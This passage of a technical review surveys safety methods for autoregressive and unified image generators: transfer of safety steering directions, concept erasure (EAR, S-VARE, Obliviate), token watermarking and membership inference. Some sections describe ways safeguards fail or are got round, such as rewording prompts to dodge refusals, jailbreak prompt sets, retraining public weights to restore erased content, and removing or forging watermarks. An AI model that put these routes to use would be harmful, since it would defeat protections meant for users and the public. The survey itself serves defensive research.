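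The two studies' findings could both be right because they tested neurons differently. Li and colleagues required each neuron to have a measurable effect by itself, whereas Yu and colleagues tested a group together. A mechanism spread across many neurons could produce an effect in the group test even if no single neuron had a measurable effect. Yu and colleagues' image and audio examples also included text, which may account for some of the overlap. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) reports a result in between, with moderate overlap between the safety neurons for text and images and partial transfer from one to the other.

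These results suggest that models refuse harmful images largely through a mechanism they learned from text, but that images trigger it less reliably than text does. The evidence covers only reading images, not generating them.

### Moving a safety direction into an image generator

Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, took safety directions from language models such as Llama-3.1-8B and used them in separate image generators. Their direction differs from a refusal direction. They collected 1,000 pairs of prompts that describe nearly the same scene, one safely and one unsafely, such as a man lying on a pavement and a bloodied corpse in the same place. They then averaged the differences between the two activations:

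v_source = average of [h(safe prompt) − h(unsafe prompt)]

Adding this direction makes a picture milder instead of making the model refuse.

Two models represent the same prompt with different numbers, so the researchers needed a mapping T between them. They ran 27,000 harmless texts through both models and fitted T to predict each text's activation in the target model from its activation in the source model. One version of T is a rigid mapping, similar to a rotation, which preserves angles and lengths. Another uses ridge regression, which can also stretch and shrink the space. The researchers fitted T without any unsafe examples, then used it to carry the safety direction from the source model to the target model.

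A mapping can make a direction too long or too short, so the researchers rescaled the result before adding it:

v_target = β · ‖v_source‖ · T(v_source) / ‖T(v_source)‖

h′ = h + α · v_target

β is the ratio between typical activation sizes in the two models. The steering strength α was 3 for Z-Image-Turbo and 5 for the other three generators in the main comparison. The table gives the results with Llama-3.1-8B as the source. The attack success rate is the percentage of 4,703 risky prompts that produced an image flagged by at least one of two classifiers. The researchers measured FID, the measure of image quality for which lower is better, on ordinary captions.

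| Generator | Attack success, unsteered | Rigid mapping | Ridge mapping | Random direction | FID, unsteered | Rigid mapping | Ridge mapping | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux1-Schnell | 30.7 | 3.8 | 11.0 | 28.1 | 29.2 | 34.4 | 35.5 | 31.8 |
| Flux1-Dev | 28.6 | 3.5 | 12.4 | 29.9 | 34.5 | 49.1 | 42.4 | 36.6 |
| Qwen-Image | 38.4 | 8.7 | 17.1 | 22.2 | 31.5 | 43.1 | 33.9 | 42.1 |
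| Z-Image-Turbo | 30.4 | 0.2 | 10.5 | 17.1 | 31.7 | 73.5 | 42.2 | 45.8 |

The rigid mapping gave the lowest attack success rates, but it usually reduced image quality more. With this mapping, Z-Image-Turbo produced almost no unsafe pictures, but its FID more than doubled, so many of its pictures may have become safe only because they no longer showed what the prompt described. Random directions also lowered attack success in Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo while making the pictures worse, which supports this explanation.

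Damage can't explain everything, though, because Qwen-Image had a lower attack success rate and a much better FID with the ridge mapping than with a random direction. The ridge results were also close to those for a direction learned from unsafe prompts in the target model itself. That learned direction gave attack success rates of 8.5% in Flux1-Schnell and 16.3% in Qwen-Image.

The method also worked on Wan2.2, a video generator. The attack success rate fell from about 75% at a steering strength of −3 to about 7% at a strength of 5. But a negative strength pushes the model towards unsafe content, so this drop overstates the improvement over the unsteered model.

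These generators use diffusion or flow matching, so a safety direction can evidently transfer from a language model to an image system without shared weights or a shared autoregressive design. If transfer works between separate systems, its success in a unified model would not show that unification caused it, which weakens one argument for unified models.

However, Poppi and colleagues steered only the part of each generator that processes the prompt (the text encoder T5-XXL in the Flux models, Qwen2.5-VL in Qwen-Image and Qwen3 in Z-Image-Turbo). They therefore transferred the direction from one model's representation of text to another's. They left the diffusion model unchanged, and it generated an image from a milder representation of the prompt. The results are good evidence that different models represent unsafe text in similar ways, but not that they represent text and images in similar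 ways.

A refusal direction doesn't always transfer, even between text models. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found a single direction that controls refusal in diffusion language models but had no effect in an autoregressive one. Poppi and colleagues, by contrast, fitted a mapping for each pair of models before moving a direction between them.

Steering does not depend on image tokens either, because researchers can also steer the part of a diffusion system that makes the image. *Steering Fields* (2026) changes the noisy image inside a flow-matching model, computing a new steering direction at each step of generation. It reports the best results so far on safety steering benchmarks.

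### What sharing weights could add

In a fully autoregressive unified model, the same layers process text and image tokens. A direction found in text could therefore act on image tokens directly, with no mapping between models. Whether it has the right effect there would need to be tested, because the model could still represent the same idea differently in text and images.

In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) tested this with three such models, UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid. They chose eight everyday concepts, including emotion, age, cleanness and colour. For each one, they wrote 100 pairs of short sentences that differed only in the concept, such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". They averaged the difference in activations between the two sentences in each pair to get a text direction, and used 100 pairs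 of edited images to get an image direction in the same way. They then added each direction to the activations of the tokens the model was generating, in both text and images.

An AI judge compared the steered outputs with unsteered ones. The researchers averaged its verdicts over a range of steering strengths and calculated

recovery = success of the text direction on images / success of the image direction on images

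A recovery of 1 means that a direction found in text steered images as well as one found in images. Averaged over all models and concepts, recovery was 1.04 from text to images and 0.68 from images to text. Emotion reached 0.95 both ways, but the concept of left and right hardly transferred, with 0.08 from text to images and 0.01 from images to text.

The average of 1.04 overstates the transfer because weak image directions in Emu3.5 and Liquid raised the ratio. UniAR is a stricter test because its image directions worked well. When used to steer UniAR's middle layers, text directions had 84% of the effect that image directions had on images. Even a direction from formal to colloquial language changed how formally people dressed in UniAR's images.

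The researchers also found a pattern in UniAR that resembles the image shift in MARS. Text and images occupied separate regions, and the average activation for happy images was more than ten times closer to the average for sad images than to the average for happy sentences. Yet the direction from sad to happy was similar in text and images, with a cosine similarity of 0.47, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. A model can evidently represent text and images in separate regions and still use some of the same directions in both.

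However, some changes made in text do not carry over to images. Zeng and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers edited facts on the text side of unified models, and most of the edits did not appear in generated images.

None of the eight concepts was refusal or harm. The researchers expect that a steering method that makes a model safer in text should also transfer to images, but they did not test this. Refusal is a harder case than happiness because image tokens can show a happier scene but cannot express a refusal. Adding a refusal direction to them might make the picture milder, damage it or do nothing. A direction from unsafe to safe scenes, like the one Poppi and colleagues used, seems better suited to image tokens. A refusal direction would make more sense just before the image begins, while the model can still answer in words.

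Safety steering of autoregressive image generators is rare but not untried. Zeng and colleagues cite *Conditioned Activation Transport for T2I Safety Steering* (2026) as one of the few studies that steer the image tokens of such a model. That method changes the activation z of each token as follows:

z′ = z + α · C(z̄) · (T(z̄) − z̄)

Here z̄ is the average activation over all tokens, and T is a learned function that maps unsafe activations to safe ones. C controls whether the method steers. It is zero when the content looks harmless, which leaves the picture unchanged. Poppi and colleagues explain that this method learns from the activations of the model it steers. It therefore doesn't show whether a direction found only in text would make generated images safer.

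A direct test would take a refusal direction and a safe-scene direction from the text side of a model such as Emu3.5. Researchers would add the refusal direction before the image begins and the safe-scene direction to the image tokens, then compare each one's effect with that of a random direction of the same length. They would need to measure the effect on harmless pictures as well as harmful ones, because the results for Z-Image-Turbo show how easily a damaged picture can be mistaken for a safe one.

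### Recognising harm without refusing it

A representation of harm shared by text and images may not be enough to produce refusals. In *Question, Then Affirm*, Xu, Wang and Zhu (2026) found that image generators' refusals don't reliably follow the meaning of the finished picture. A generator may block a harmful message requested in one form but produce a picture that conveys it when the request takes another form. The researchers had no access to the internals of these commercial systems, so they couldn't tell whether the model or a filter made each decision.

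They looked for a possible explanation in an open language model, using only text. They selected 13 cases in which the model refused a direct harmful statement but not a reworded version with the same meaning. The model still interpreted the reworded version as harmful, but its internal state differed from the one produced by the direct version. When they restored the direct version's state at one layer, the model refused in 12 of the 13 cases. Restoring only the part of the difference linked to the rewording led to refusal in 11 cases. When they first removed that part's component along a refusal direction, the model refused in only one.

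A fixed correction, averaged from those cases, restored refusals in 11 of 15 new ones. It also made the model refuse two of 26 harmless requests that it had previously answered. These are small, selected samples, and Xu and colleagues do not claim that image generators work the same way. But the result agrees with the earlier finding that fine-tuned language models can still encode harm after they stop refusing. A unified model could likewise represent a harmful scene similarly in text and images and still draw it.

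## Can unwanted content be removed from an autoregressive image model?

Researchers can make an autoregressive image model much less likely to generate nudity, a brand or a chosen object, and the best methods barely affect its other images. Graphic violence is harder to remove. None of the three main methods was published with a test of whether further training brings the content back.

Removal matters most for models with public weights, because anyone who downloads one can leave out the filters, force it into image mode to get around a written refusal, or turn off steering at run time. Concept erasure changes the weights themselves so that the model no longer generates the chosen content.

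Developers could also filter the training data and retrain the model from scratch, but that is expensive, and they would have to repeat it every time they discovered a new problem. *VCE* adds that even models trained on carefully filtered data can produce unsafe images. *OBLIVIATE* (Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues, 2026) reports that concept erasure has already been applied to leading diffusion models such as FLUX.2.

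### Why the existing methods don't fit

Several methods remove knowledge from language models. RMU, for example, maps suspicious activations to random noise, while ELM trains a model to give harmful words a lower probability. This makes sense for text, where a single word can name a toxin. But an image token describes only a small patch, and the same token might be used to draw bare skin, a face or a peach. Image tokens also have to fit together in two dimensions, so suppressing some can spoil a picture without removing the concept.

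Methods for diffusion models have the opposite problem, because they rely on correcting the whole image at every step. One of the best known, ESD (2023), uses a frozen copy of the model to calculate a training target:

ε_target = ε(xₜ | ∅) − η · [ε(xₜ | c) − ε(xₜ | ∅)]

Here ε(xₜ | c) is the noise that the frozen copy predicts in the noisy image xₜ when the prompt is the concept c, and ε(xₜ | ∅) is its prediction for an empty prompt. The bracketed term is the change in the prediction when the concept is added. The target shifts the prediction in the opposite direction, with a strength set by η, and the trained copy learns to predict this target when the prompt is c.

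Methods designed for diffusion models need changes to work on autoregressive ones. For example, Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) steers a diffusion model at run time but skips the first denoising steps to preserve the composition. An autoregressive model that works in raster order generates the top of the picture first, so the same delay would leave the top unprotected.

Many methods for diffusion models also edit the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the image. LlamaGen and Janus-Pro have no such layers, because they process the prompt and the image as one sequence. But Infinity, an autoregressive model that generates images by next-scale prediction, does have them.

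Some methods work on both diffusion and autoregressive models. In *VCE*, the original LlamaGen produced 101 exposed breasts and genitals in a test with risky prompts. An adapted version of SLD, a diffusion method, reduced this only to 78, but another diffusion method, CRE, reduced it to 38. The preference training designed for LlamaGen reduced it to 11, and also worked on the diffusion model FLUX.1-dev. *Uni-AdaVD* (2026) applies one erasure method to diffusion models and to Switti-AR, an autoregressive generator, where it left less nudity than any other method compared.

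### EAR

*EAR* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adapted ESD to Janus-Pro-7B. Applying it to randomly chosen patches made the pictures worse, and a model trained to forget "nudity" still responded to "naked".

They therefore used many pairs of prompts, each with one prompt that contains the concept and one with a harmless substitute. The trained copy of the model receives the first prompt and learns to imitate what a frozen copy does with the second. For each window W of neighbouring image tokens, the loss is

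L_W = Σ ‖hₜ − hₜ′‖², summed over the positions t in W

Here hₜ is the trained copy's internal output at position t, and hₜ′ is the frozen copy's output for the substitute prompt. Training updates the weights only after a whole window, so a single odd token has less influence.

The best window length was 100 tokens for nudity, 48 for churches and 24 for Van Gogh's style. Janus-Pro's 576 image tokens form a 24 × 24 grid, so these windows cover about four rows, two rows and one row. Fan and colleagues suggest that concepts covering more of the picture need longer windows, but Van Gogh's style covers the whole picture and worked best with the shortest window.

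To protect other content, training ignores any window whose loss is below 0.05, on the assumption that the concept makes little difference there. It also changes only five of the transformer's layers and stops after 50 steps.

### VARE and S-VARE

Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Safety Gap*, found that a direct adaptation of diffusion erasure made a next-scale model's pictures collapse, because errors in the coarse grids spread to the finer ones. Their framework, VARE, prevents the collapse by giving the trained model and the frozen one the same coarse grids:

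L_VARE = average over i of ‖p_θ(rᵢ | r′₁, …, r′ᵢ₋₁, c*) − p₀(rᵢ | r′₁, …, r′ᵢ₋₁, c)‖²

The prompt c* contains the concept and c does not. The grids r′ come from a picture that the original model, p₀, generated from c. Because both models continue the same harmless picture, the trained model p_θ only has to learn to ignore the unwanted words.

S-VARE, the full method, replaces the squared difference with a loss suited to Infinity, which predicts each token as a series of bits:

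L_erase = −Σᵢ Fᵢ · log p_θ(r′ᵢ | r′₁, …, r′ᵢ₋₁, c*)

The filter Fᵢ removes tokens from the loss if they are already close enough to the harmless picture. A bit counts as wrong if the model gives its correct value a probability below one half, and a token stays in the loss only if more than a quarter of its bits are wrong. Infinity can tolerate the errors in the other tokens because its original training included deliberate errors in up to 30% of bits.

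A second loss protects other content. It penalises any difference between the original and the trained model's predictions when the prompt is harmless:

L_preserve = Σᵢ KL( p₀(rᵢ | r′₁, …, r′ᵢ₋₁, c) ‖ p_θ(rᵢ | r′₁, …, r′ᵢ₋₁, c) )

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. The researchers trained Infinity-2B's cross-attention and feed-forward layers on 50 prompt pairs.

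### Obliviate

Obliviate (June 2026) works on models that generate images one token at a time. Shakibania and colleagues argue that EAR's training signal is unstable because it compares predictions from two different pictures. After a few rows, the same position might show sky in one picture and a wall in the other, so the difference between the predictions has little to do with the concept being removed.

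Obliviate uses a single picture, which a frozen copy of the model generates from the unwanted prompt c. At each position k, the frozen copy predicts the next token twice from the same earlier image tokens, once with the prompt and once without it. The target combines the two sets of logits:

z_target = z(x₁, …, xₖ₋₁, ∅) − η · [z(x₁, …, xₖ₋₁, c) − z(x₁, …, xₖ₋₁, ∅)]

Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the second always has a logit of 0. The first has a logit of 2 with the prompt (a probability of 88%) and 1 without it (73%). With η = 2, the first token's target logit is 1 − 2 · (2 − 1) = −1, which is a probability of 27%.

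The loss averages the difference between the target and the trained model's prediction over all N tokens:

L = (1/N) · Σₖ KL( p_target,ₖ ‖ p_θ,ₖ )

No separate loss protects other content, but where the prompt makes no difference, the bracket is zero and the target equals the original prediction, so there is nothing to correct. Matching whole distributions also helps preserve image quality. Training Liquid towards single target tokens instead reduced nudity by about as much, but gave a worse FID (23.2 instead of 15.4).

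VARE and Obliviate both compare predictions for the same picture, but the picture is harmless in VARE and harmful in Obliviate. Obliviate therefore teaches the model to turn away from a harmful picture it has already begun. This might help against attacks that supply the beginning of a picture, though Shakibania and colleagues did not test that.

### How well the methods work

The table shows results from each method's own paper. "Before" and "after" are the percentages of test images in which a classifier detected the concept. The papers used different prompts and different sets of ordinary images for FID, so only the change within a row is meaningful.

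| Method | Model | Erased concept | Before | After | FID before | FID after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAR | Janus-Pro-7B | Nudity | 57.7 | 24.8 | 25.4 | 50.4 |
| EAR | Janus-Pro-7B | Church | 100 | 11 | 25.4 | 29.6 |
| EAR | Janus-Pro-7B | Van Gogh's style | 100 | 8 | 25.4 | 32.3 |
| S-VARE | Infinity-2B | Nudity | 53.0 | 3.0 | 31.1 | 32.8 |
| S-VARE | Infinity-2B | Church | 94.2 | 4.4 | 31.1 | 31.5 |
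| S-VARE | Infinity-2B | Van Gogh's style | 76.0 | 8.2 | 31.1 | 32.1 |
| Obliviate | Liquid | Nudity | 45.8 | 3.7 | 14.2 | 15.4 |
| Obliviate | Liquid | Gore | 87.7 | 39.1 | 14.2 | 16.8 |
| Obliviate | Liquid | Coca-Cola | 94.6 | 5.2 | 14.2 | 14.3 |
| Obliviate | Emu3-Gen | Nudity | 45.9 | 5.0 | 12.1 | 15.3 |
| Obliviate | Emu3-Gen | Gore | 86.9 | 56.8 | 12.1 | 16.2 |
| Obliviate | Emu3-Gen | Coca-Cola | 98.7 | 4.1 | 12.1 | 14.2 |

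FID can miss damage close to the erased concept. After S-VARE removed nudity, the number of harmless body parts, such as feet, fell from 112 to 57. Erasing objects did less damage. When Zhong and colleagues erased ten kinds of object one at a time, a classifier's average accuracy fell from 77.9% to 2.5% on the erased object, but only to 76.9% on the others.

Much of S-VARE's success comes from the shared coarse grids. With those grids, a version of ESD reduced the number of exposed intimate body parts in Infinity-2B's images from 158 to 26, while S-VARE reduced it to 5. The ESD version removed churches slightly better than S-VARE, but accuracy on other objects fell from 76.0% to 58.1%. S-VARE kept that accuracy at 75.7%, so when it removes objects, its special losses mainly protect the model's other abilities.

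Shakibania and colleagues compared EAR and Obliviate on Janus-Pro. The first four columns show how often a classifier found nudity in images generated from four sets of prompts. Two of the sets, Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion, contain prompts designed to get around safeguards.

| Janus-Pro version | T2I-RiskyPrompt | I2P | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | FID after nudity erasure | Gore | Coca-Cola |
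|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.1 | 14.4 | 55.8 | 18.7 | 12.4 | 94.7 | 87.8 |
| Fine-tuned on safe images | 45.7 | 10.5 | 51.0 | 14.6 | 11.9 | 86.2 | 32.2 |
| EAR | 28.3 | 6.0 | 11.6 | 0.8 | 31.6 | 88.1 | 85.6 |
| Obliviate | 18.1 | 5.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 12.3 | 77.8 | 0.2 |

Obliviate removed more unwanted content than EAR in every test except MMA-Diffusion, where they were almost equal, and did far less damage to other pictures. EAR's high FID is credible because Fan and colleagues also saw FID double. Its failure on Coca-Cola is less certain because Shakibania and colleagues trained that version of EAR themselves, and EAR's best window length varies by concept. They also adjusted Obliviate's strength η for each concept on Janus-Pro.

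*Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models* made a second direct comparison, using Infinity-8B and 4,703 risky prompts. The original model produced 211 exposed body parts. EAR left 163 and raised FID from 29.3 to 95.0, but it was at a disadvantage because Fan and colleagues designed it for a model that predicts tokens one by one. S-VARE left 82 with an FID of 30.1, and the paper's own method left 75 with an FID of 29.9. The paper's method changes the model only at the 5% of positions that respond most strongly to the unwanted words, which cut training time from 35 minutes to 6.

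Neither comparison includes both S-VARE and Obliviate, so it is unclear which works better.

Gore remains the main failure. With Obliviate, the classifier still flagged 39% to 78% of the pictures, depending on the model. Violence can take many forms, unlike a logo, which has a fixed design. The gore classifier also detects other inappropriate content, so some of the flagged pictures may not show gore.

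Removing several concepts at once can also be difficult. Shakibania and colleagues trained small adapters for Janus-Pro, each to erase one kind of object, and then merged them. With one or two adapters, the erased objects never appeared. With three, they appeared in 12% of images, and with five, in 48%. Zhong and colleagues erased ten kinds of object together from Infinity-2B, and the erased objects appeared in an average of 3.7% of images. Merging adapters may therefore be the problem, though the two studies also used different models.

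### Rewording and retraining

How well erasure works can depend on the wording used in training. When Shakibania and colleagues trained Emu3-Gen to erase the Coca-Cola logo using a description of its white lettering on a red background, the model still drew the logo in 91% of tests with prompts that named the brand, compared with 4% when they used the brand's name in training. For nudity, a list of related terms worked much better than the single word.

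Users can exploit the same weakness. *EMMA* (2025) found that text-to-image models can still draw an erased concept when a prompt describes it without naming it. For example, after dogs have supposedly been erased, a model may still draw one from the prompt "a loyal and energetic companion with a wagging tail".

S-VARE was more robust than this might suggest. Zhong and colleagues used only the word "naked" in training, yet the success rate of Ring-A-Bell's attack prompts fell from 75.9% to 7.4%. However, those prompts were developed against diffusion models. Someone with the weights could search for prompts that work on the erased model. Shakibania and colleagues leave such attacks to future work.

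Further training is a more serious threat to a public model, because its users can change the weights again. The papers on EAR, S-VARE and Obliviate report no test of this. Relearning an erased concept may well take little training. Obliviate erased nudity from Emu3-Gen in only 30 training steps, and common personalisation methods can teach an image model a new subject from three to five pictures. A developer who erases a concept with adapters also has to merge them into the weights before release, because otherwise users can leave them out.

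### Does the model also forget the concept in text?

A unified model could lose the ability to draw something yet still recognise and describe it. This might be useful, since a model that no longer draws gore could still identify it in a user's photograph. If erasure also damaged recognition, the model would become worse at checking pictures for harm.

None of the three papers tests this for an erased concept. The question hardly applies to S-VARE, because Infinity only generates images. Fan and colleagues changed layers that Janus-Pro uses for both text and images but did not test the model's understanding afterwards. After Shakibania and colleagues erased up to five kinds of object from Janus-Pro, its score on POPE, a set of questions about whether particular objects appear in a picture, stayed between 87.5 and 87.8. This suggests that general recognition survived, but POPE does not specifically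 test the erased objects.

There is more evidence on the other direction, from text to images. In *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) edited facts on the text side of three unified models, for example to make a model say that apples are blue. They then asked for pictures without mentioning the new fact. With the editing method that transferred best, BLIP3o-4B gave the new answer in text 76.3% of the time, but only 18.5% of its pictures showed the new fact. Asking the models to state the relevant fact before drawing raised accuracy by up to 18.6 percentage points.

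*Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) reports a similar split in Bagel and OmniGen2. Training the models to understand new knowledge left their image generation nearly unchanged. Unlearning a harmful topic in text may therefore leave a model able to draw it. However, these studies add or change knowledge rather than erase it, and Bagel and OmniGen2 are hybrids.

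A change may spread further in a model that shares more of its network between text and images. In *Continual Adaptation Across Modalities* (2026), training on new tasks lowered general image generation scores by up to 5.8 percentage points in Chameleon, which shares the most parameters of the four models studied, but barely changed them in Janus-Pro and Bagel. Shakibania and colleagues ran their POPE check only on Janus-Pro, which has separate image encoders and output layers for understanding and generation. Liquid shares more of its network between these two tasks, so erasing a concept from the images it generates might damage its understanding more.

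## Do watermarks and privacy tests built for text work on image tokens?

Watermarks and privacy tests built for text can work on image tokens, but only after changes. A text watermark is easy to add to an image's tokens but hard to detect afterward, because the detector receives only pixels. Privacy tests for text identify few of an image model's training images unless they also use each image's label or caption. With that change, they reveal far more about large autoregressive models than the best tests reveal about diffusion models.

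### How a text watermark works

A watermark is a signal hidden in the content itself, rather than in a file's metadata, that lets a developer recognise its model's output later. The standard method for text, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023, changes how the model samples each token. A secret key and the previous token seed a random choice of favoured tokens, which make up a share c of the vocabulary, and the software adds a constant δ to their logits.

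Adding δ = 2 to the logits of the favoured tokens multiplies their odds relative to the other tokens by e² ≈ 7.4. If the favoured tokens had 25% of the probability before, they now have 1.85 / (1.85 + 0.75) ≈ 71%. The method has little effect when the model is almost certain of the next token, as often happens in text. Image tokens are harder to predict, so a watermark can affect them more.

The detector needs the key and the tokeniser but not the model. It counts the favoured tokens, g, among all N tokens and calculates

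z = (g − cN) / √(N c (1 − c))

The z-score is how many standard deviations the count is above what we'd expect by chance. Without a watermark, z is above 2.3 only about 1% of the time.

### The detector gets different tokens back

In *Watermarking Autoregressive Image Generation*, Jovanović, Labiad and colleagues (2025) converted 1,000 answers from a Llama model into text and back into tokens, and 99.5% of the tokens matched. Only 66% matched for unedited pictures from Taming, an early image transformer. An image tokeniser is trained to reproduce pixels, and its training doesn't require a decoded picture to produce the same tokens when it is encoded again.

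Suppose a picture has 1,024 tokens, c is 0.25 and 70% of the tokens are favoured when the model generates them. With every token intact, z is about 33. If a share s of the tokens survives and the others change at random, the expected share of favoured tokens is 0.7s + 0.25(1 − s), so z is about 33s. The table applies this calculation to the survival rates for Taming.

| Edit | Tokens that survive | z in the example |
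|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 22 |
| Strong JPEG compression | 31% | 10 |
| Blur | 26% | 8.6 |
| Noise | 17% | 5.7 |
| Doubled brightness | 11% | 3.7 |
| Rotation by 10 degrees | 2% | 0.7 |
| Mirror image | 1% | 0.3 |
| Crop to 75%, then enlarge | 1% | 0.3 |

If 10% of the tokens survive, z is about 3.3. About one unmarked picture in 2,000 would score that high by chance. That looks convincing for a single picture, but a developer who checked a billion pictures would get hundreds of thousands of false alarms.

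The example also assumes one fixed list of favoured tokens. If the list depends on the previous token, the detector needs both tokens to survive. If losses were independent, only about 10% of pairs would survive JPEG compression, and z would fall from 10 to about 3. Jovanović and colleagues therefore used a fixed list for images from Chameleon. In text, outsiders can work out a fixed list fairly easily. The researchers expect this to be harder for images if the developer keeps the tokeniser private, but they did not test it.

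### Making the tokens come back

Their first remedy is to retrain the decoder, D, together with a copy of the encoder, E′, that only the detector uses. Training reduces

L = ‖ẑ − E′(a(D(ẑ)))‖²

Here ẑ stands for the codebook vectors of the picture's tokens, and a is a random edit, such as compression or a slight rotation. A second loss keeps the pictures close to those from the original decoder. The transformer, the codebook and the original encoder don't change, so the developer doesn't have to retrain the image model. For Chameleon, this training took two and a half hours on eight H200 chips.

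The second remedy deals with rotation, mirroring and cropping. The researchers add another faint watermark, which carries a different message in each quarter of the picture. The detector uses these messages to identify how someone altered the picture, reverses the change and then looks for the token watermark.

The table gives the percentage of watermarked pictures detected at a false-positive rate of 1%. "Ordinary edits" are blur, noise, compression and brightening. "Redrawing" means adding noise to a picture and having a diffusion model clean it up. TrustMark is a neural network that adds a watermark to a finished picture from any generator. The researchers tested the last three methods on Stable Diffusion 2.1.

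| Method | Unedited | Ordinary edits | Rotation, mirroring, cropping | Redrawing | Neural compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon, text method | 98 | 50 | 2 | 80 | 82 |
| With retrained tokeniser | 99 | 89 | 2 | 82 | 88 |
| With retrained tokeniser and alignment signal | 97 | 76 | 64 | 81 | 86 |
| TrustMark on Chameleon's pictures | 100 | 97 | 74 | 64 | 99 |
| Stable Signature (diffusion) | 100 | 71 | 71 | 39 | 54 |
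| Tree-Ring (diffusion) | 100 | 89 | 36 | 81 | 85 |
| Gaussian Shading (diffusion) | 100 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 |

The alignment signal greatly improves detection after a picture has been moved, but it worsens detection after ordinary edits. Those edits can distort the signal, so the detector sometimes corrects for a rotation that never happened. The method also fails if someone destroys the signal and then crops the picture.

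Robustness alone is a weak reason to prefer token watermarks. TrustMark beat the full token method on every test except redrawing, and it does not depend on how the model generates pictures. Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading hide a pattern in a diffusion model's starting noise, and their detectors run the diffusion process backwards to recover it. Gaussian Shading was perfect except when the picture had been moved, and moved pictures are also the main weakness of the basic token method.

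Token watermarks also have a false-positive rate that follows from a known formula, and a detector can combine evidence from text and images. Jovanović and colleagues tested this combination on illustrated articles generated by Chameleon, replacing some of the text tokens to imitate paraphrasing. With 10% of the tokens replaced, the test detected about 90% of the articles from text alone and 100% from text and an unedited image. With an unedited image, detection stayed above 94% even when so many tokens had been replaced that the text alone gave almost no signal. But with a very noisy image and 10% of the tokens replaced, the combined test detected fewer than 60% of the articles, so including a damaged image can be worse than using the text alone.

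The method also works on speech, though less well. For Moshi, a model that generates speech as tokens, only 36% of the tokens were unchanged after re-encoding. The watermark was still detectable in 97% of unedited clips. After retraining, it was detectable in 80% of clips with ordinary edits such as filtering or added noise. Changing the speed or timing reduced detection to 24%, with or without retraining.

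Jovanović and colleagues did not test video. Its longer token sequences would help, because z grows with the square root of the number of tokens, but not enough to make up for lost alignment. In the earlier example, replacing the picture with a clip that has 30 times as many tokens would raise z after cropping only from 0.3 to 1.8.

### Clusters and bits

A re-encoded token is often wrong but similar to the original. *ClusterMark* (Lukovnikov, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses this by sorting the codebook into 64 clusters of similar tokens and favouring whole clusters, so a token still counts towards the watermark if it changes to another in the same cluster. On 256-pixel images from LlamaGen, this raised detection from 7% to 66% after blurring and from 71% to 98% after another model had regenerated the image. Retraining the encoder to recognise clusters raised detection after blurring to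 93%.

The disadvantage of clustering is that the model can no longer swap a token for a near-identical favoured one, because its close neighbours are all in the same cluster. Jovanović and colleagues tried a similar idea and saw a clear loss of quality. Lukovnikov and colleagues report only a small loss, with an FID of 6.12 compared with 6.01 for unwatermarked images. *A Watermark for Auto-Regressive Image Generation Models* (2025) calls the underlying problem "retokenization mismatch" and presents a watermark designed not to distort the model's output distribution.

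*BitMark for Infinity* (Kerner, Meintz et al., 2025) watermarks bits instead of tokens. Infinity predicts each token as a series of bits and has 2³² possible tokens. Only 2.4% of the tokens in a picture survive re-encoding, but about 77% of the bits do, although half would match by chance. BitMark slightly favours certain patterns of neighbouring bits, such as 01 and 10. In one test, these patterns made up 57.6% of the bit pairs in a watermarked picture, compared with 49.7% in an ordinary one. The difference is small, but the z-score was still 88, which implies about 330,000 bits per picture.

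BitMark's detector found the watermark in 98.8% of pictures after a crop to 70% and in all of them after JPEG compression. It found the mark in 99.9% after rotations of up to 20 degrees, but in only 20% after rotations of up to 180 degrees. The watermark also carries over to other models. After Stable Diffusion 2.1 was fine-tuned on 1,000 watermarked pictures, the detector found the mark in 98.9% of the model's new pictures. A developer could use the detector to keep AI-generated pictures out of future training data.

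Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues (2026) later found, in *On the Robustness of Watermarking for Autoregressive Image Generation*, that attackers can remove most token watermarks without much damage to the picture. BitMark resists removal but is easier to forge, so an attacker could make a detector label a real photograph as AI-generated. A stricter detection threshold would reject more forgeries but also miss the fainter marks in pictures from models trained on watermarked images.

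Other researchers are extending these methods. *Autoregressive Images Watermarking through Lexical Biasing* (2025) presents a watermark designed to survive regeneration. *UniMark* (2026) describes a watermark for both next-token and next-scale models that carries a message of several bits, instead of only showing that a watermark is present.

### Was this picture in the training set?

A membership inference test estimates whether a model trained on a particular image. An artist could use one to check whether a company had trained on a painting without permission, but someone else could use it to find out whether a person's photograph was in a private dataset. Researchers usually report the share of training images a test correctly identifies when it wrongly flags 1% of other images. Random guessing would identify 1% of the training images.

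Privacy tests for language models look for text that the model predicts unusually well, which suggests that the text was in the training set. One common method averages the log-probabilities of a text's least likely tokens, which should be higher if the model was trained on that text. This works poorly on images. *ICAS* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) found that next-scale models gave similar probabilities to training images and new ones.

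Image models offer another clue, because many of them learn to generate pictures both with and without a label or caption y. A test can therefore measure how much the label helps:

score = Σᵢ [ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, y) − log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ]

The label tends to raise the probability of an image's tokens more if the model saw the two together in training. Suppose it makes each token 10% more likely for a training image and 5% more likely for a new one. Over 256 tokens, the total scores differ by 256 × ln(1.10 / 1.05) ≈ 12, so a tiny difference per token becomes easy to detect. Yu and colleagues give more weight to tokens with low scores, because a few high scores can make a new image look like a training image.

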